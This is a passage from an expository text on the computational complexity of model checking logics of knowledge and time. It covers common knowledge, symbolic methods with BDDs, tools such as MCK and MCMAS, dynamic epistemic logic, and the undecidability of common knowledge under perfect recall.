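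On a row of 1,000 worlds, a program that rechecks every remaining world in each round makes about half a million checks, whereas the search visits each world once. A more efficient program rechecks a world only after one of its neighbours has been removed, so it does essentially the same amount of work as the search.

### Adding time

CTL already requires this kind of search, since EF φ holds when a path of transitions leads to a state satisfying φ, just as ¬C_G ¬φ holds when a chain of links leads to one. Under the observational view, the worlds are the reachable states, so a program can use the same algorithm for both, following transitions for EF φ and links for ¬C_G ¬φ.

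Adding common knowledge leaves the complexity unchanged. According to *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, model checking under the observational view is P-complete for CTL with knowledge and PSPACE-complete for LTL and CTL* with knowledge, with or without C_G. These are the same classes as for the temporal logics alone. A P-complete problem is as hard as any in P, and researchers believe that such problems gain little from parallel processors.

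For LTL, the program can replace C_G φ in a larger formula with a new atomic fact, because the truth of C_G φ at a point depends only on the current state. Suppose φ is a temporal formula such as F "the message has arrived". The program first uses ordinary LTL model checking to find the reachable states from which every run satisfies φ. It then searches the group's links among the reachable states and records the result as the new atomic fact. This search takes little computation compared with the LTL steps.

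If the environment has a fairness condition, the search must also exclude every state that does not occur on any fair run. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, point out that agents implicitly know such states are impossible. A chain through such a state could wrongly refute common knowledge, as could a chain through an unreachable state.

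### Models too large to list

Designers usually describe a system as a program with variables rather than listing its states, and each additional Boolean variable can double the number of states. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, illustrate this with the dining cryptographers, David Chaum's protocol for sending messages anonymously. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid for their dinner. Each pair of neighbours flips a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, a cryptographer paid.

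The specification requires that, if the number is odd, a cryptographer who did not pay knows that one of the others did, but not which one. The protocol works for any number of cryptographers. Lomuscio and Penczek reported checks with eight or more, on models with about 10^36 states. No program could list that many states, but 120 Boolean variables are enough to encode them.

For such compact descriptions, Huang and van der Meyden report that model checking is PSPACE-complete both for CTL and for CTL with knowledge under the observational view. Checking common knowledge also takes only polynomial memory. To refute C_G φ, an algorithm can guess a chain of states one link at a time, storing only the current state and the number of links so far. With m variables, a state takes m bits. A shortest chain has fewer than 2^m links, so the count also takes m bits. Any problem that can be solved in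 polynomial memory with guesses can also be solved in polynomial memory without them.

Model checking is PSPACE-complete both for LTL on a listed model and for CTL on a compact one. The difficulty with LTL comes from the formula, which is usually short, while the difficulty with CTL on a compact model comes from the program, which is usually much longer.

### Handling many states at once

Symbolic model checking avoids listing states by representing a whole set of them as a Boolean function, which is true for exactly the states in the set. The usual data structure is the ordered binary decision diagram (BDD). One way to build a BDD is to start with a tree that tests the variables one after another, then merge identical parts and drop tests that make no difference. For the function a ∨ (b ∧ c), the tree has seven tests and eight leaves, while the diagram has only three tests. If a is true,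 the result is true. Otherwise, the diagram tests b and, if b is true, c.

Once the order of the variables is fixed, every function has exactly one such diagram. A program can therefore test whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams, and so detect when a fixed-point iteration has stopped changing.

An indistinguishability relation is a set of pairs of states, so its diagram has two copies of each variable. The relation holds when the variables the agent observes have equal values in both copies. The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the variables. With k observed variables, it needs about 3k tests if each variable is next to its copy. If all the originals come before all the copies, the diagram needs a separate branch for each combination of the k values, which takes more than 2^k tests.

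The model checker MCK computes C_G φ by the fixed-point iteration described above, using diagrams instead of lists. It starts with the set of all states that can occur.

Even when the diagrams are small, the check can be slow because it may take very many rounds. In the counter that runs from 0 to 2^m − 1, with p false only at the top, each round after the first removes a single number. Every set the iteration produces has the form "all numbers up to some limit", so its diagram needs at most one test per bit. With 30 bits, the diagrams never have more than 30 tests, but the iteration takes over a billion rounds to reach the empty set. A program could instead compute which states lie within two links of each other, then four, then eight, and finish in about 30 rounds. However, the diagrams for such relations can be much larger than those for sets.

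### Tools and measured times

MCMAS and MCK are the main model checkers for knowledge and time. MCMAS uses the observational view. Its input language describes each agent by its local states, its possible actions, a protocol listing the actions allowed in each local state, and rules for how the local state changes. Specifications may combine CTL with operators for individual, common and distributed knowledge, strategies and obligations. MCK supports linear and branching time, explicit fixed points and all four views, but restricts the formulas for some combinations. MCTK combines CTL* with knowledge.

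In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (May 2025), Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden used MCK to check whether agreement protocols decide as early as possible. The earliest an agent can decide is when it meets the condition in van der Meyden's knowledge-based program, which requires common belief among the nonfaulty agents. The set of nonfaulty agents differs from run to run, so the researchers wrote this condition as a greatest fixed point instead of using a fixed group G. They also let the agents observe the time, which gives the clock view.

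One of the protocols, FloodSet, comes from a textbook by Nancy Lynch. In every round, each agent sends all the others the set of starting values it has seen so far. After round t + 1, where t is the maximum number of faulty agents, it decides on the lowest value it has seen. Checking the protocol with MCK showed that three agents, up to two of which may crash, can decide after two rounds instead of three. Either no agent crashed in one of these rounds, so all the agents still running have seen the same values, or two agents have crashed and only one is left, so disagreement is impossible. Alpturer, van der Meyden and two colleagues have since proved that n − 1 rounds are enough for n agents whenever t is at least n − 1.

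MCK can also perform synthesis, in which it works out the test for deciding. The designer leaves a gap in the protocol for the test and specifies what the agent must know when the test is true. The table gives some running times for crash failures with two possible starting values and a ten-minute limit. The last column is for a version of FloodSet in which agents also count the messages they receive in each round.

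| Agents | Maximum faulty | FloodSet, checking | FloodSet, synthesis | FloodSet with a count, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 s | 5 min 40 s | 28 s |
| 5 | 1 | 6.2 s | 26 s | over 10 min |
| 5 | 5 | 1 min 12 s | over 10 min | over 10 min |
| 6 | 1 | 1 min 13 s | over 10 min | over 10 min |
| 6 | 2 | over 10 min | over 10 min | over 10 min |

Many of the computations that exceeded the limit had run for as long as two days in earlier tests without finishing. For Dwork and Moses's protocol, which tracks more information, the check took about half a second with two agents and exceeded the limit with three, even when the model covered only one round. The number of rounds generally had little effect on the running time, while an extra variable for each agent increased it greatly.

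Common knowledge does not seem to be the main cause of the poor scaling. In the same experiments, synthesis scaled even worse for a version of the problem in which agents may decide at different times, although the program for that version contains no common knowledge operator. With three agents, synthesis took up to three minutes if they announced only their decisions, and exceeded the limit if undecided agents also sent messages about their starting values. With four agents, it exceeded the limit in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because the agents also exchanged different messages. But in all these protocols the number of messages per round grows with the square of the number of agents, and the paper notes that BDD methods tend to cope with only 100 to 200 variables.

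Common knowledge did slow the check indirectly, because it ruled out a faster method. Bounded model checking encodes all executions up to some length as one Boolean formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for variable values that make the formula true. The method suits properties that a single example can establish, such as the existence of a path or a chain. MCK could not use this method here because the condition for deciding involves a greatest fixed point and the specification also requires that agents lack certain knowledge. When the specification covered only the agents' decisions, without any knowledge operators, the SAT-based method checked Dwork and Moses's protocol with five agents and up to four failures in 2 minutes 5 seconds.

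The paper recommends using synthesis on very small systems to suggest a rule for when to decide, model checking on slightly larger ones to test the rule, and a proof by hand to establish it for any number of agents.

### Events that change what agents know

Dynamic epistemic logic describes a changing situation without using an environment. It starts from a Kripke model and represents each event by an event model, a structure that Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998. An event model lists the events that might be taking place and specifies which of them each agent can tell apart. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for it to happen, and may have postconditions, which change atomic facts.

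The product update combines the two:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of event e is true at world w.
- An agent cannot tell (w, e) from (v, f) if it can tell neither w from v nor e from f.
- The atomic facts at (w, e) are those at w, with any changes that e makes.

*Logics of Communication and Change* (van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi, 2006) gives an example with three cards, p, q and r. Alice, Bob and Carol each hold one card and have seen only their own. There are six possible deals, and no agent can tell a deal from the one in which the other two have swapped cards. Alice then shows her card to Bob. Carol sees her do this but cannot see which card it is. The event model has three events, "Alice shows p", "Alice shows q" and "Alice shows r", and only Carol cannot tell them apart.

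Exactly one event is possible in each deal, so the new model again has six worlds. Alice and Carol keep all their links. Bob loses his, because he can now see Alice's card, which differs between any two deals he could not tell apart before. Before the event, the links of Alice and Bob joined all six deals into a ring, so the two had common knowledge only of what was true in every deal. Afterwards, only Alice's links remain of these, and they join the deals into three separate pairs. Alice holds the same card in both deals of a pair, so her card is common knowledge between her and Bob. Her card is not common knowledge among all three players, but the fact that Bob knows the whole deal is.

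A formula of dynamic epistemic logic can contain event models. [E, e]φ means that if event e of the event model E can happen, then φ is true after it. A program could check such a formula by computing the product with each event model in turn, but thirty event models with two events each can turn a single world into over a billion. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) proved in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that model checking without common knowledge is PSPACE-complete, whereas checking a formula without events is in P.

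The algorithm stores a world of the final model as a short list of the original world and the events that followed, instead of building the products. To check K_i φ, it runs through all the lists one at a time, reusing the same memory. If the preconditions of a list's events were true when the events happened, and agent i has a link to that list from the current one, the algorithm checks that φ is true there.

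### A search by halving

With C_G, a chain through the final model may be exponentially long, so the program cannot store it. Charrier and Schwarzentruber, in *Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Common Knowledge*, keep the problem in PSPACE by cutting the chain in half repeatedly. To find out whether a chain of at most 2^k links leads from x to y, their procedure works as follows:

1. If k = 0, check whether x and y are the same world or some member of the group has a link between them.
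2. Otherwise, try every world z in turn as a midpoint. Use the same procedure to check for a chain of at most 2^(k−1) links from x to z, and then for another from z to y.

C_G φ is false at x if a path through the accessibility relations of the agents in G leads from x to a world y where φ is false. The procedure looks for a path of at most 2^k steps, with k large enough for 2^k to exceed the number of worlds. It picks a midpoint z and searches each half of the path recursively. Each level of the recursion stores only the two endpoints and the midpoint, and the search of the second half reuses the memory from the first. If thirty events have produced a billion worlds from one, about thirty levels are enough. The procedure also has to check that each midpoint exists by evaluating the preconditions of its events. A precondition may contain C_G and require another search, but that search always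 involves fewer events, so the recursion ends.

The procedure uses less memory but more time, because it tries a huge number of midpoints and repeatedly recomputes the same answers. The same idea removes the guesses from the algorithm for concurrent programs.

Charrier and Schwarzentruber show that the bound stays the same if the starting model and the event models are given by short descriptions. For example, the model for n muddy children has 2^n worlds, one for each combination of muddy foreheads. A short description needs only one variable for each child. It describes the links of child a with the instruction "give the variable for a's forehead any value". Charrier and Schwarzentruber see the PSPACE result as some justification for using BDDs in this logic, as the tool DEMO does.

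If all events are public announcements, model checking is still in P. An announcement only removes worlds, so a model never grows. Van Benthem and colleagues describe an algorithm that labels the announced formula first, hides the worlds where it is false, and labels the rest of the formula on the remaining worlds.

### Satisfiability becomes harder

Charrier and Schwarzentruber also settled how hard it is to decide whether a formula with both C_G and event models has a model. A problem is in NEXPTIME if an algorithm that may make guesses solves it in exponential time, and in 2EXPTIME if an algorithm without guesses solves it in time bounded by 2^(2^n), where n is a fixed power of the input size. With two or more agents, each problem in the table is complete for the class shown.

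| Language | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | P | PSPACE |
| Knowledge and common knowledge | P | EXPTIME |
| Knowledge and event models | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Knowledge, common knowledge and event models | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

Adding common knowledge leaves both entries for model checking unchanged but raises both for satisfiability. The 2EXPTIME upper bound comes from a larger version of the deletion method in the previous section, in which the program must also record which subformulas are true after each possible sequence of events. There are exponentially many combinations of a subformula and a sequence, so there are doubly exponentially many sets of them to use as worlds.

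For the lower bound, Charrier and Schwarzentruber write a short formula that describes a two-player game on a tape with exponentially many cells. Common knowledge lets the formula state rules for every cell of every tape, and atomic facts number the cells in binary, as in the counter formula. It is harder to require that a cell keeps its symbol from one move to the next, because the two copies of the cell may be exponentially many links apart. The formula does this by using events to choose a number publicly, one bit at a time, and requiring that, whatever the number, the cells with that number on the two tapes match. These events change atomic facts, and Charrier and Schwarzentruber left open whether satisfiability is equally hard when events can only change what agents know.

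### Why announcements cannot be rewritten away

Without common knowledge, every formula with announcements is equivalent to one without them. Write [φ]ψ for "if φ is true, then ψ is true after a public announcement of φ". For individual knowledge there is the equivalence

[φ]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [φ]ψ).

On the right, the announcement applies to a shorter formula. Similar equivalences move it past "not" and "and" until it applies only to atomic facts. An announcement does not change atomic facts, so [φ]p can be replaced with φ → p, which removes the announcement.

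For C_G there is no such equivalence in the ordinary language. The obvious candidate, φ → C(φ → p), says that if φ is true, it is common knowledge that φ implies p, but this is not equivalent to [φ]C p. Suppose φ is the statement that the counter is not at 3, and it is announced at world 0 of the five-world row. The announcement removes world 3 and splits the row, so only worlds 1 and 2 are still reachable from 0. Since p is true at worlds 0, 1 and 2, C p is now true at 0. But the candidate formula is false at 0 in the original row, because world 4 is reachable from 0 and satisfies φ but not p.

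The announcement removes chains that pass through a world where φ is false, whereas C follows every chain. Van Benthem and colleagues therefore add an operator for relativised common knowledge. C_G(φ, ψ) means that ψ is true at the end of every chain of one or more links in which φ is true at each world after the first. Ordinary common knowledge is the case where φ is a formula that is always true. The missing equivalence is then

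[φ]C_G ψ ↔ (φ → C_G(φ, [φ]ψ)).

In the example, C("the counter is not at 3", p) is true at 0, because no chain can get past 2. A similar equivalence applies when the formula after the announcement contains relativised common knowledge, so all announcements can again be eliminated.

The new operator makes checking only slightly harder. On a listed model, the search ignores links that lead to worlds where φ is false, so model checking remains in P. Satisfiability remains EXPTIME-complete. Rewriting formulas to remove announcements, however, can make them much longer, because the equivalence for relativised common knowledge produces three copies of the announced formula. If announcements are nested ten deep inside one another's announced formulas, the innermost may appear 3^10 = 59,049 times. It is therefore better for a model checker to process announcements directly.

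Relativised common knowledge can also express properties that announcements and ordinary common knowledge together cannot. Van Benthem and colleagues give the example C(p, ¬K p), for a single agent whose links may be one-way. This formula is true when every chain of worlds where p is true ends at a world where the agent does not know p. Relativised common knowledge follows these chains without changing the model. Announcing p does not have the same effect, because it removes all the worlds where p is false, and the agent then knows p everywhere.

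The proof that no other formula will do uses two long parallel lines of worlds where p is true. Each world links to the next one down its line and to a hub where p is false, and the hub links back to the top of both lines. One line has an extra world at its lower end, where p is true and from which no links leave. The agent knows p there, since no linked world makes p false. C(p, ¬K p) is therefore false at the top of that line and true at the top of the other. Ordinary common knowledge cannot distinguish the two tops, because every world is reachable from both through the hub. A formula with announcements could distinguish them only if its evaluation reached the lower ends, and the lines can be made too long for that, whatever the formula.

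Events that only some agents observe require a richer language still. After such an event, a chain runs through pairs of worlds and events, and each world must satisfy the precondition of its event. Van Benthem and colleagues treat the event model as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states as it reads a sequence. The states are the events, and the sequence is the chain of worlds. Stephen Kleene proved that any finite automaton can be converted into an expression built from sequence, choice and repetition. Propositional dynamic logic, originally a logic of programs, has operators for all such expressions. With agents' links in place of program steps, it can describe what is common knowledge after any finite event model.

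Satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete for propositional dynamic logic and 2EXPTIME-complete for Charrier and Schwarzentruber's formulas. The two classes are known to differ, so no efficient translation into propositional dynamic logic can remove the events from all of these formulas.

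## What does perfect memory cost before common knowledge is added?

Perfect recall makes model checking computationally demanding even when K_i is the only knowledge operator in the specification, because a finite environment can then generate infinitely many situations that differ in what the agents know.

A single agent's knowledge depends on its information set, the set of states the system might be in given everything the agent has observed. There are only finitely many combinations of an actual state and an information set, at most d·2^d in an environment with d states. With two agents, each must also consider what the other's information set might be, what the other thinks the first agent's information set might be, and so on. In the message system, each tick after an arrival adds another level.

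### Rebuilding the model at every tick

Under synchronous perfect recall, agents can always tell traces of different lengths apart, so a program can treat each length separately. A progression structure, as van der Meyden defines it, is a Kripke model together with a map from its worlds to states of the environment. The first structure has one world for each initial state. Each tick produces the next structure:

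1. For every world, and every state that can follow the state it maps to, create a new world that maps to the new state.
2. Give agent i a link between two new worlds if i had a link between the old ones and makes the same observation in both new states.

The worlds of each structure correspond to the traces of one length. To check a formula about knowledge, including C_G, at a particular trace, a program builds the structures up to that trace's length and runs the ordinary algorithm for finite models on the last one. The structures may grow exponentially with time, but a program need not store them in full. Shilov and Garanina prove that checking a formula at a given trace is PSPACE-complete for a language with knowledge, common knowledge and operators for single steps of the system. They look for chains of links by the halving method described earlier.

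Formulas such as AG φ and EF φ are harder because they concern traces of every length. A program could stop if the structures began to repeat, and merging bisimilar worlds that map to the same state sometimes makes them repeat. The pump with the coloured lamp has only two traces of each length, and the agent can always tell them apart. Nothing changes after the tank is full, so all later structures are the same.

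In the message system, merging bisimilar traces never makes the structure smaller. The 2n − 1 traces of length n form the chain described earlier, and no two of them are bisimilar because they lie at different distances from its end. The structure therefore gains two worlds at every tick and is never the same at two different ticks.

### k-trees

A formula of knowledge depth k depends on only k levels of knowledge, so a program can discard the rest. A k-tree records these levels:

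- A 0-tree is a state.
- A (k + 1)-tree consists of a state, called its root, and a non-empty set of k-trees for each agent.

The 0-tree of a trace is its last state. Its (k + 1)-tree has this state as the root, and agent i's set contains the k-trees of all the traces that i cannot distinguish from it. A 1-tree therefore gives the actual state and each agent's information set. In the message system, where the message is unsent in w, in transit in t and delivered in d, only five 1-trees ever occur:

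| Shortest trace | Root | Sender's set | Receiver's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| wd | d | t, d | d |
| wt | t | t, d | w, t |
| ww | w | w | w, t |
| wdd | d | d | d |

The traces wdd and wddd have the same 1-tree and the same 2-tree. Their 3-trees differ because the sender knows at wddd, but not at wdd, that the receiver knows that the sender knows the message has arrived.

A program can update a k-tree without looking at the rest of the trace. When the system moves to a new state s, the new root is s. To build agent i's new set, the program takes each tree in the old set and updates it in the same way to every state that can follow its root and looks the same to i as s. At wd, for example, the sender's set is {t, d}. Both t and d lead only to d, so at wdd the set is {d}.

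The number of possible trees grows very fast with k. Let C_k be the number of k-trees for n agents and d states. A (k + 1)-tree has d possible roots and at most 2^(C_k) possible sets for each agent, so

C_(k+1) ≤ d · (2^(C_k))^n.

With two agents and three states, this gives:

- 3 trees at level 0
- at most 3·(2³)² = 192 at level 1
- at most 3·(2^192)² = 3·2^384 at level 2, a number with 117 digits.

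The message system has two agents and three states. At level 3, the number of digits in the bound on its trees is itself a number with 116 digits. But only five of the 192 possible 1-trees occur in the system, so a program that generates trees only as it reaches them may generate far fewer than the bound.

### Checking a finite system instead

Shilov and Garanina use k-trees to reduce the infinite problem to model checking a finite system. For a formula of knowledge depth k, the system's states are the trees of levels 0 to k. A clock transition updates a tree without changing its level. A transition for agent i leads from a tree to any member of i's set, one level down. K_i φ then means that φ is true after every transition for agent i, and the temporal operators follow the clock transitions. A trace satisfies the original formula exactly when its k-tree satisfies the translated one, so the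 standard algorithm for CTL gives the answer.

In the formula EF K_s K_r p, p is "the message has arrived", and K_s and K_r refer to the sender and the receiver. To check the formula, the program starts with the 2-tree of the trace w and follows the ticks. At the 2-tree of wdd, a step for the sender followed by one for the receiver always leads to d, where p is true, so the formula is true at the start.

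Van der Meyden designed his original k-trees for formulas about knowledge alone. In these trees, a step for one agent never follows another step for the same agent, because K_s K_s p means the same as K_s p and the second step would be redundant. Shilov and Garanina had to allow such steps because a temporal operator can come between the two knowledge operators. For example, K_s AX K_s p means that the sender knows now that it will know p at the next tick, which can be true while K_s p is still false.

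The running time is proportional to the length of the formula if the other quantities are fixed, but it contains a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the knowledge depth. *Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall* (van der Meyden and Shilov, 1999) had already used similar trees for LTL. Its algorithm builds an automaton that reads infinite sequences of trees, then tests whether the automaton accepts any.

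### Why the tower is unavoidable

No algorithm can avoid the tower in general, because model checking with perfect recall can be used to decide which sentences of weak second-order arithmetic are true, a problem already known to be non-elementary. These sentences are about the natural numbers, with zero, successor ("the next number"), equality and membership. Their variables stand for numbers or finite sets of numbers. For example, we can write that every non-empty finite set contains a number whose successor is not in the set.

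Shilov and Garanina use a trace to encode the values of all the variables. For a set variable Z, the state at each tick has an entry that is "in" or "out", depending on whether the corresponding number is in Z, or "finished" if Z has no more members. If Z is {0, 2}, the entries are "in", "out", "in" and then "finished" at every later tick. Number variables have similar entries.

In the first version of the encoding, every variable has its own agent. The agent for Z sees everything in the state except the entry for Z and the truth values that depend on it. Two traces are therefore indistinguishable to this agent exactly when they give all the other variables the same values. "There is a set Z such that ψ" becomes, roughly,

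EF ¬K_Z ¬(all entries are finished ∧ ψ).

The agent's link changes the value of Z and no other variable. The operator EF first lengthens the trace, in case the new set contains numbers too large for the old one. The added entries for the other variables are all "finished", so their values stay the same. "For every set Z" becomes AG and K_Z in the same way. A sentence with many quantifiers thus becomes a formula with many nested knowledge operators.

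The second version of the encoding needs only two agents. It stores every value twice, as an original and a copy. Agent 1 sees only the copies, and agent 2 sees only the originals. To change Z, the formula first follows a link for agent 1, which may change any of the originals, and checks that only Z's original has changed. It then follows a link for agent 2, which may change the copies, and checks that they match the originals again.

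The encoding can make the environment exponentially larger than the sentence, but the conclusion still holds. If a tower of exponentials of some fixed height were enough for model checking, a tower one level higher would be enough for weak second-order arithmetic, but no tower of fixed height is enough for that theory.

### What each alternation costs

Knowledge depth overstates the difficulty, since repeated operators for one agent can share an information set. Alternation depth is a better measure, which counts the switches between different agents' operators in a nesting, starting at one for the first operator. The formula K_s AX K_s AX K_s p has knowledge depth 3 but alternation depth 1.

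In *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano determined exactly how the complexity of model checking depends on alternation depth, which had been an open question for twenty years. For formulas of alternation depth at most k, with k at least 1, the problem is (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete. This holds for LTL, CTL and CTL* with knowledge, under both synchronous and asynchronous perfect recall.

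| Alternation depth at most | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_s AF K_s p | PSPACE-complete |
| 2 | K_s AF K_r p | EXPSPACE-complete |
| 3 | K_s K_r AF K_s p | 2-EXPSPACE-complete |

The algorithm removes one alternation at a time. It first builds a larger system in which each state contains an original state and an information set for every agent. With three states and two agents, the larger system has at most 3·2^6 = 192 states, which is also the bound on 1-trees. Subformulas of alternation depth 1 depend only on the current state of this system, so the algorithm can evaluate them and replace each with a new atomic fact. In K_r K_s p, for instance, it replaces K_s p with a fact q that is true wherever p holds throughout the sender's information set. The resulting formula, K_r q, has one fewer alternation.

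Each round makes the system exponentially larger, and k − 1 rounds reduce the alternation depth to 1. The last level does not need another exponential increase because the algorithm explores a path through the enlarged system one step at a time and stores only the current state and information sets. There may be exponentially many information sets, but storing each one takes only one bit per state.

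Asynchronous recall needs a different rule for updating information sets, because an agent may miss steps that leave its observation unchanged. When the observation changes, the new set contains the possible next states that match the new observation, plus any states reachable from them by unnoticed steps. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

This upper bound was already known for CTL, but the best known bounds for LTL and CTL* were higher, and none of the three had a matching lower bound. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano obtained the lower bounds from a tiling problem. The task is to fill a grid with square tiles so that touching edges have the same colour. The length of each row is a tower of k − 1 exponentials. A trace lists the tiles row by row. Comparing a tile with the one above it requires matching two cells with the same column number, which may be very far apart in the trace. The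 column numbers are so long that their digits need position numbers, whose digits may need position numbers in turn. Each further exponential in the row length requires one more level of numbering and one more alternation.

For each k, the proof uses only two agents and one fixed formula, so keeping the specification short does not remove the difficulty. At alternation depth 2, the memory required can already grow exponentially with the number of states in the system.

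### Specifications that avoid the tower

Some specifications with many alternations are much easier to check. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio study formulas about knowledge and the past, with operators such as "at the previous tick" and "at some earlier time". The task is to decide whether a formula is true at every trace of the system.

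They call a formula positive if "not" applies only to atomic facts and all its knowledge operators have the form "agent i knows". A negative formula has "agent i considers it possible" instead. With S for the number of states and f for the length of the formula, the bounds are:

- S^(2f) for positive formulas, which is polynomial in the size of the system if the formula is fixed
- 2^(2·S^(f+1)) for negative formulas, which is exponential in a polynomial of that size.

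Neither bound has a tower of exponentials that grows with the nesting depth. One of their positive examples uses a version of the message system with a one-bit message. If the receiver has held the bit for n ticks, "the receiver knows that the sender knows" can be nested n times and still be true. For n = 2 and the six states of this version, Cohen and Lomuscio's bound is 6^18, or about 10^14. Earlier methods build a model whose size is at least a tower of four exponentials with 6 at the top.

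Positive formulas are easier because a counterexample is a fixed-length chain of traces. To refute K_r K_s K_r K_s p, a program only needs to find five traces, each indistinguishable from the next to the relevant agent, with p false at the end of the last. It can extend all five together, one tick at a time, storing only their current states and rejecting any extension that would let the relevant agent tell two neighbouring traces apart. It never has to track the whole set of traces that an agent considers possible.

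That set matters when a formula mixes the two kinds of operator. Cohen and Lomuscio build an automaton that accepts the traces where a formula is true. For "agent i considers φ possible", they take the automaton for φ and let it read any state that looks the same to i in place of the actual one. The new automaton may have to guess which state to read, and to negate the formula they must first remove the guesses by tracking the set of positions the automaton could be in, which adds an exponential. The height of their tower is therefore the number of times negation follows a possibility operator, counting from the innermost part of the formula outwards, and does not depend on how often the agents alternate.

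This method does not help with common knowledge. A counterexample to C p is also a chain of traces, but the chain can be any length, so no fixed number of current states is enough.

### Why no number of levels is enough for common knowledge

A k-tree has a similar limit because it records only the first k steps of any chain. Two traces of the same system can therefore have the same k-tree but differ in which facts are common knowledge.

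To see this, suppose that the message system can also start in state d, with the message already delivered. Compare two traces of the same length:

- In the first, the system starts in d and stays there for k + 1 ticks. Both agents have seen from the start that the message has gone through, and no other trace gives either of them the same observations. So p is common knowledge.
- In the second, the system starts in w, the message arrives at the first tick, and k more ticks pass. This is the trace w followed by k + 1 copies of d. The chain from it eventually leads to a trace where the message has not arrived, so p is not common knowledge.

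The second trace is more than k links away from any trace that ends in w or t, so its k-tree contains only the state d, as does the k-tree of the first. A program that keeps only k-trees must give the same answer for both traces, so it is wrong about one of them. A larger k does not help, because the same problem arises for the same pair with a longer wait. Knowing the time would not help either, since the two traces have the same length.

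A group's information set contains every state at the end of a trace that the members' links can reach. Although a single agent's information set is enough to compute its next one, storing the group's set instead would not be enough, because the order of the links also matters. Suppose the group's set is {a, b, c}, with one trace ending in each state. At the next tick, both agents learn only whether the state was b, and p is then false only if the state was c.

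If agent 1 cannot tell a from b and agent 2 cannot tell b from c, the only chain from a to c passes through b. The new observation breaks that chain, and p becomes common knowledge if the state was a. If instead agent 1 cannot tell a from c and agent 2 cannot tell c from b, the link from a to c remains and p does not become common knowledge. The group's set was the same in both cases, so a program would also have to track how the chain is arranged. Chains can grow without limit, which makes model checking undecidable once a temporal language includes C_G.

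## Why do common knowledge and perfect memory together make the problem undecidable?

In 1999 van der Meyden and Shilov proved that no algorithm can check linear-time formulas with "until" and common knowledge on all systems of two or more agents with synchronous perfect recall. Shilov and Garanina proved the same for CTL in 2002 by showing how a chain of the group's links can represent a computation.

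The proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever finishes. Shilov and Garanina turn each machine into an environment in which a suitable formula is true exactly when the machine finishes. An algorithm that could check the formula would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

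### A configuration as a trace

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that is always on one of the cells and in one of finitely many states. An instruction applies when the head is in a particular state and reads a particular symbol. It specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether to move one cell left or right. The machines considered here are deterministic, so at most one instruction applies at any moment. A configuration consists of the symbol in every cell, the position of the head and its state at a given moment.

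Shilov and Garanina give the example of a machine that doubles a row of 1s between two markers, L and R. The cells beyond R contain the blank symbol B. Under one instruction, if the head is in state q1 and reads R, it writes 1, enters state q2 and moves right. Suppose the tape contains L 0 0 R B B and the head is on R in state q1. The instruction changes the tape to L 0 0 1 B B and leaves the head on the fifth cell in state q2.

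The environment has a state for each possible content of a cell, which is either a symbol alone or a symbol together with the head in one of its states. A trace can then represent a configuration from left to right, one cell per tick, and the length of the trace is the amount of tape available. Because time in the environment corresponds to position on the tape, the agents' links have to represent the steps of the machine.

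### One step of the machine takes two links

The simplest approach, in which some agent cannot tell a configuration from the next one, fails because an agent with perfect recall compares two traces tick by tick. To confuse the two configurations above, the agent would have to overlook the change from R to 1 in the fourth cell. It would then overlook the same change in any other cell, even one far from the head, so its links would include steps that the program does not allow.

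Shilov and Garanina therefore put an intermediate word between the two configurations. It contains enough information to work out both of them.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 | Tick 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | L | 0 | 0 | R, head in q1 | B | B |
| Intermediate word | L, right | 0, right | 0, right | R, right, head leaves in q1 | B, right, head arrives in q2 | B, right |
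| Next configuration | L | 0 | 0 | 1 | B, head in q2 | B |

Each cell of the intermediate word records its old symbol and the direction of the move. The cell the head leaves also records the old state, and the cell where it arrives records the new state.

In an intermediate word, agent 1 sees only the old configuration and agent 2 sees only the new one. At tick 4, for example, agent 1 sees R with the head in q1, while agent 2 sees the 1 that the instruction writes there. In a word that spells an ordinary configuration, both agents see everything. So agent 1 cannot tell the first row of the table from the second, and agent 2 cannot tell the second from the third. A link for agent 1 followed by a link for agent 2 therefore leads from a configuration to the next one.

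The environment's transitions ensure that every intermediate word describes a legal step. This is possible because the head moves only one cell at a time, so the cell it leaves and the cell it enters are consecutive states of the trace. If the direction is right, a cell that the head leaves in q1 while reading R can be followed only by a cell that the head enters in q2. If the direction is left, the cell the head enters comes before the cell it leaves. The direction stays the same throughout a word because no transition changes it.

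These rules need care at the ends of a word. In their sketch, Shilov and Garanina do not specify which states are initial or where a word may stop. An intermediate word with direction left could therefore stop just after a cell where the head arrives, with no cell to its right for the head to leave. Agent 2 would then see a head that had not moved there from any cell, and later links could lead from it to configurations that the machine never reaches.

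The following rules exclude such words:

- Every trace begins with a cell that contains L, and L occurs nowhere else.
- The last cell has an end mark that both agents can see. After it, the environment stays in an idle state forever.
- Neither the first nor the last cell may contain half of a move if the other half would lie outside the word.

Every departure now has a matching arrival, so a configuration with one head is linked only to intermediate words with one departure and one arrival, and these lead only to configurations with one head. The number of cells also stays the same, because agents with synchronous recall can always distinguish traces of different lengths.

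### Links that run backwards

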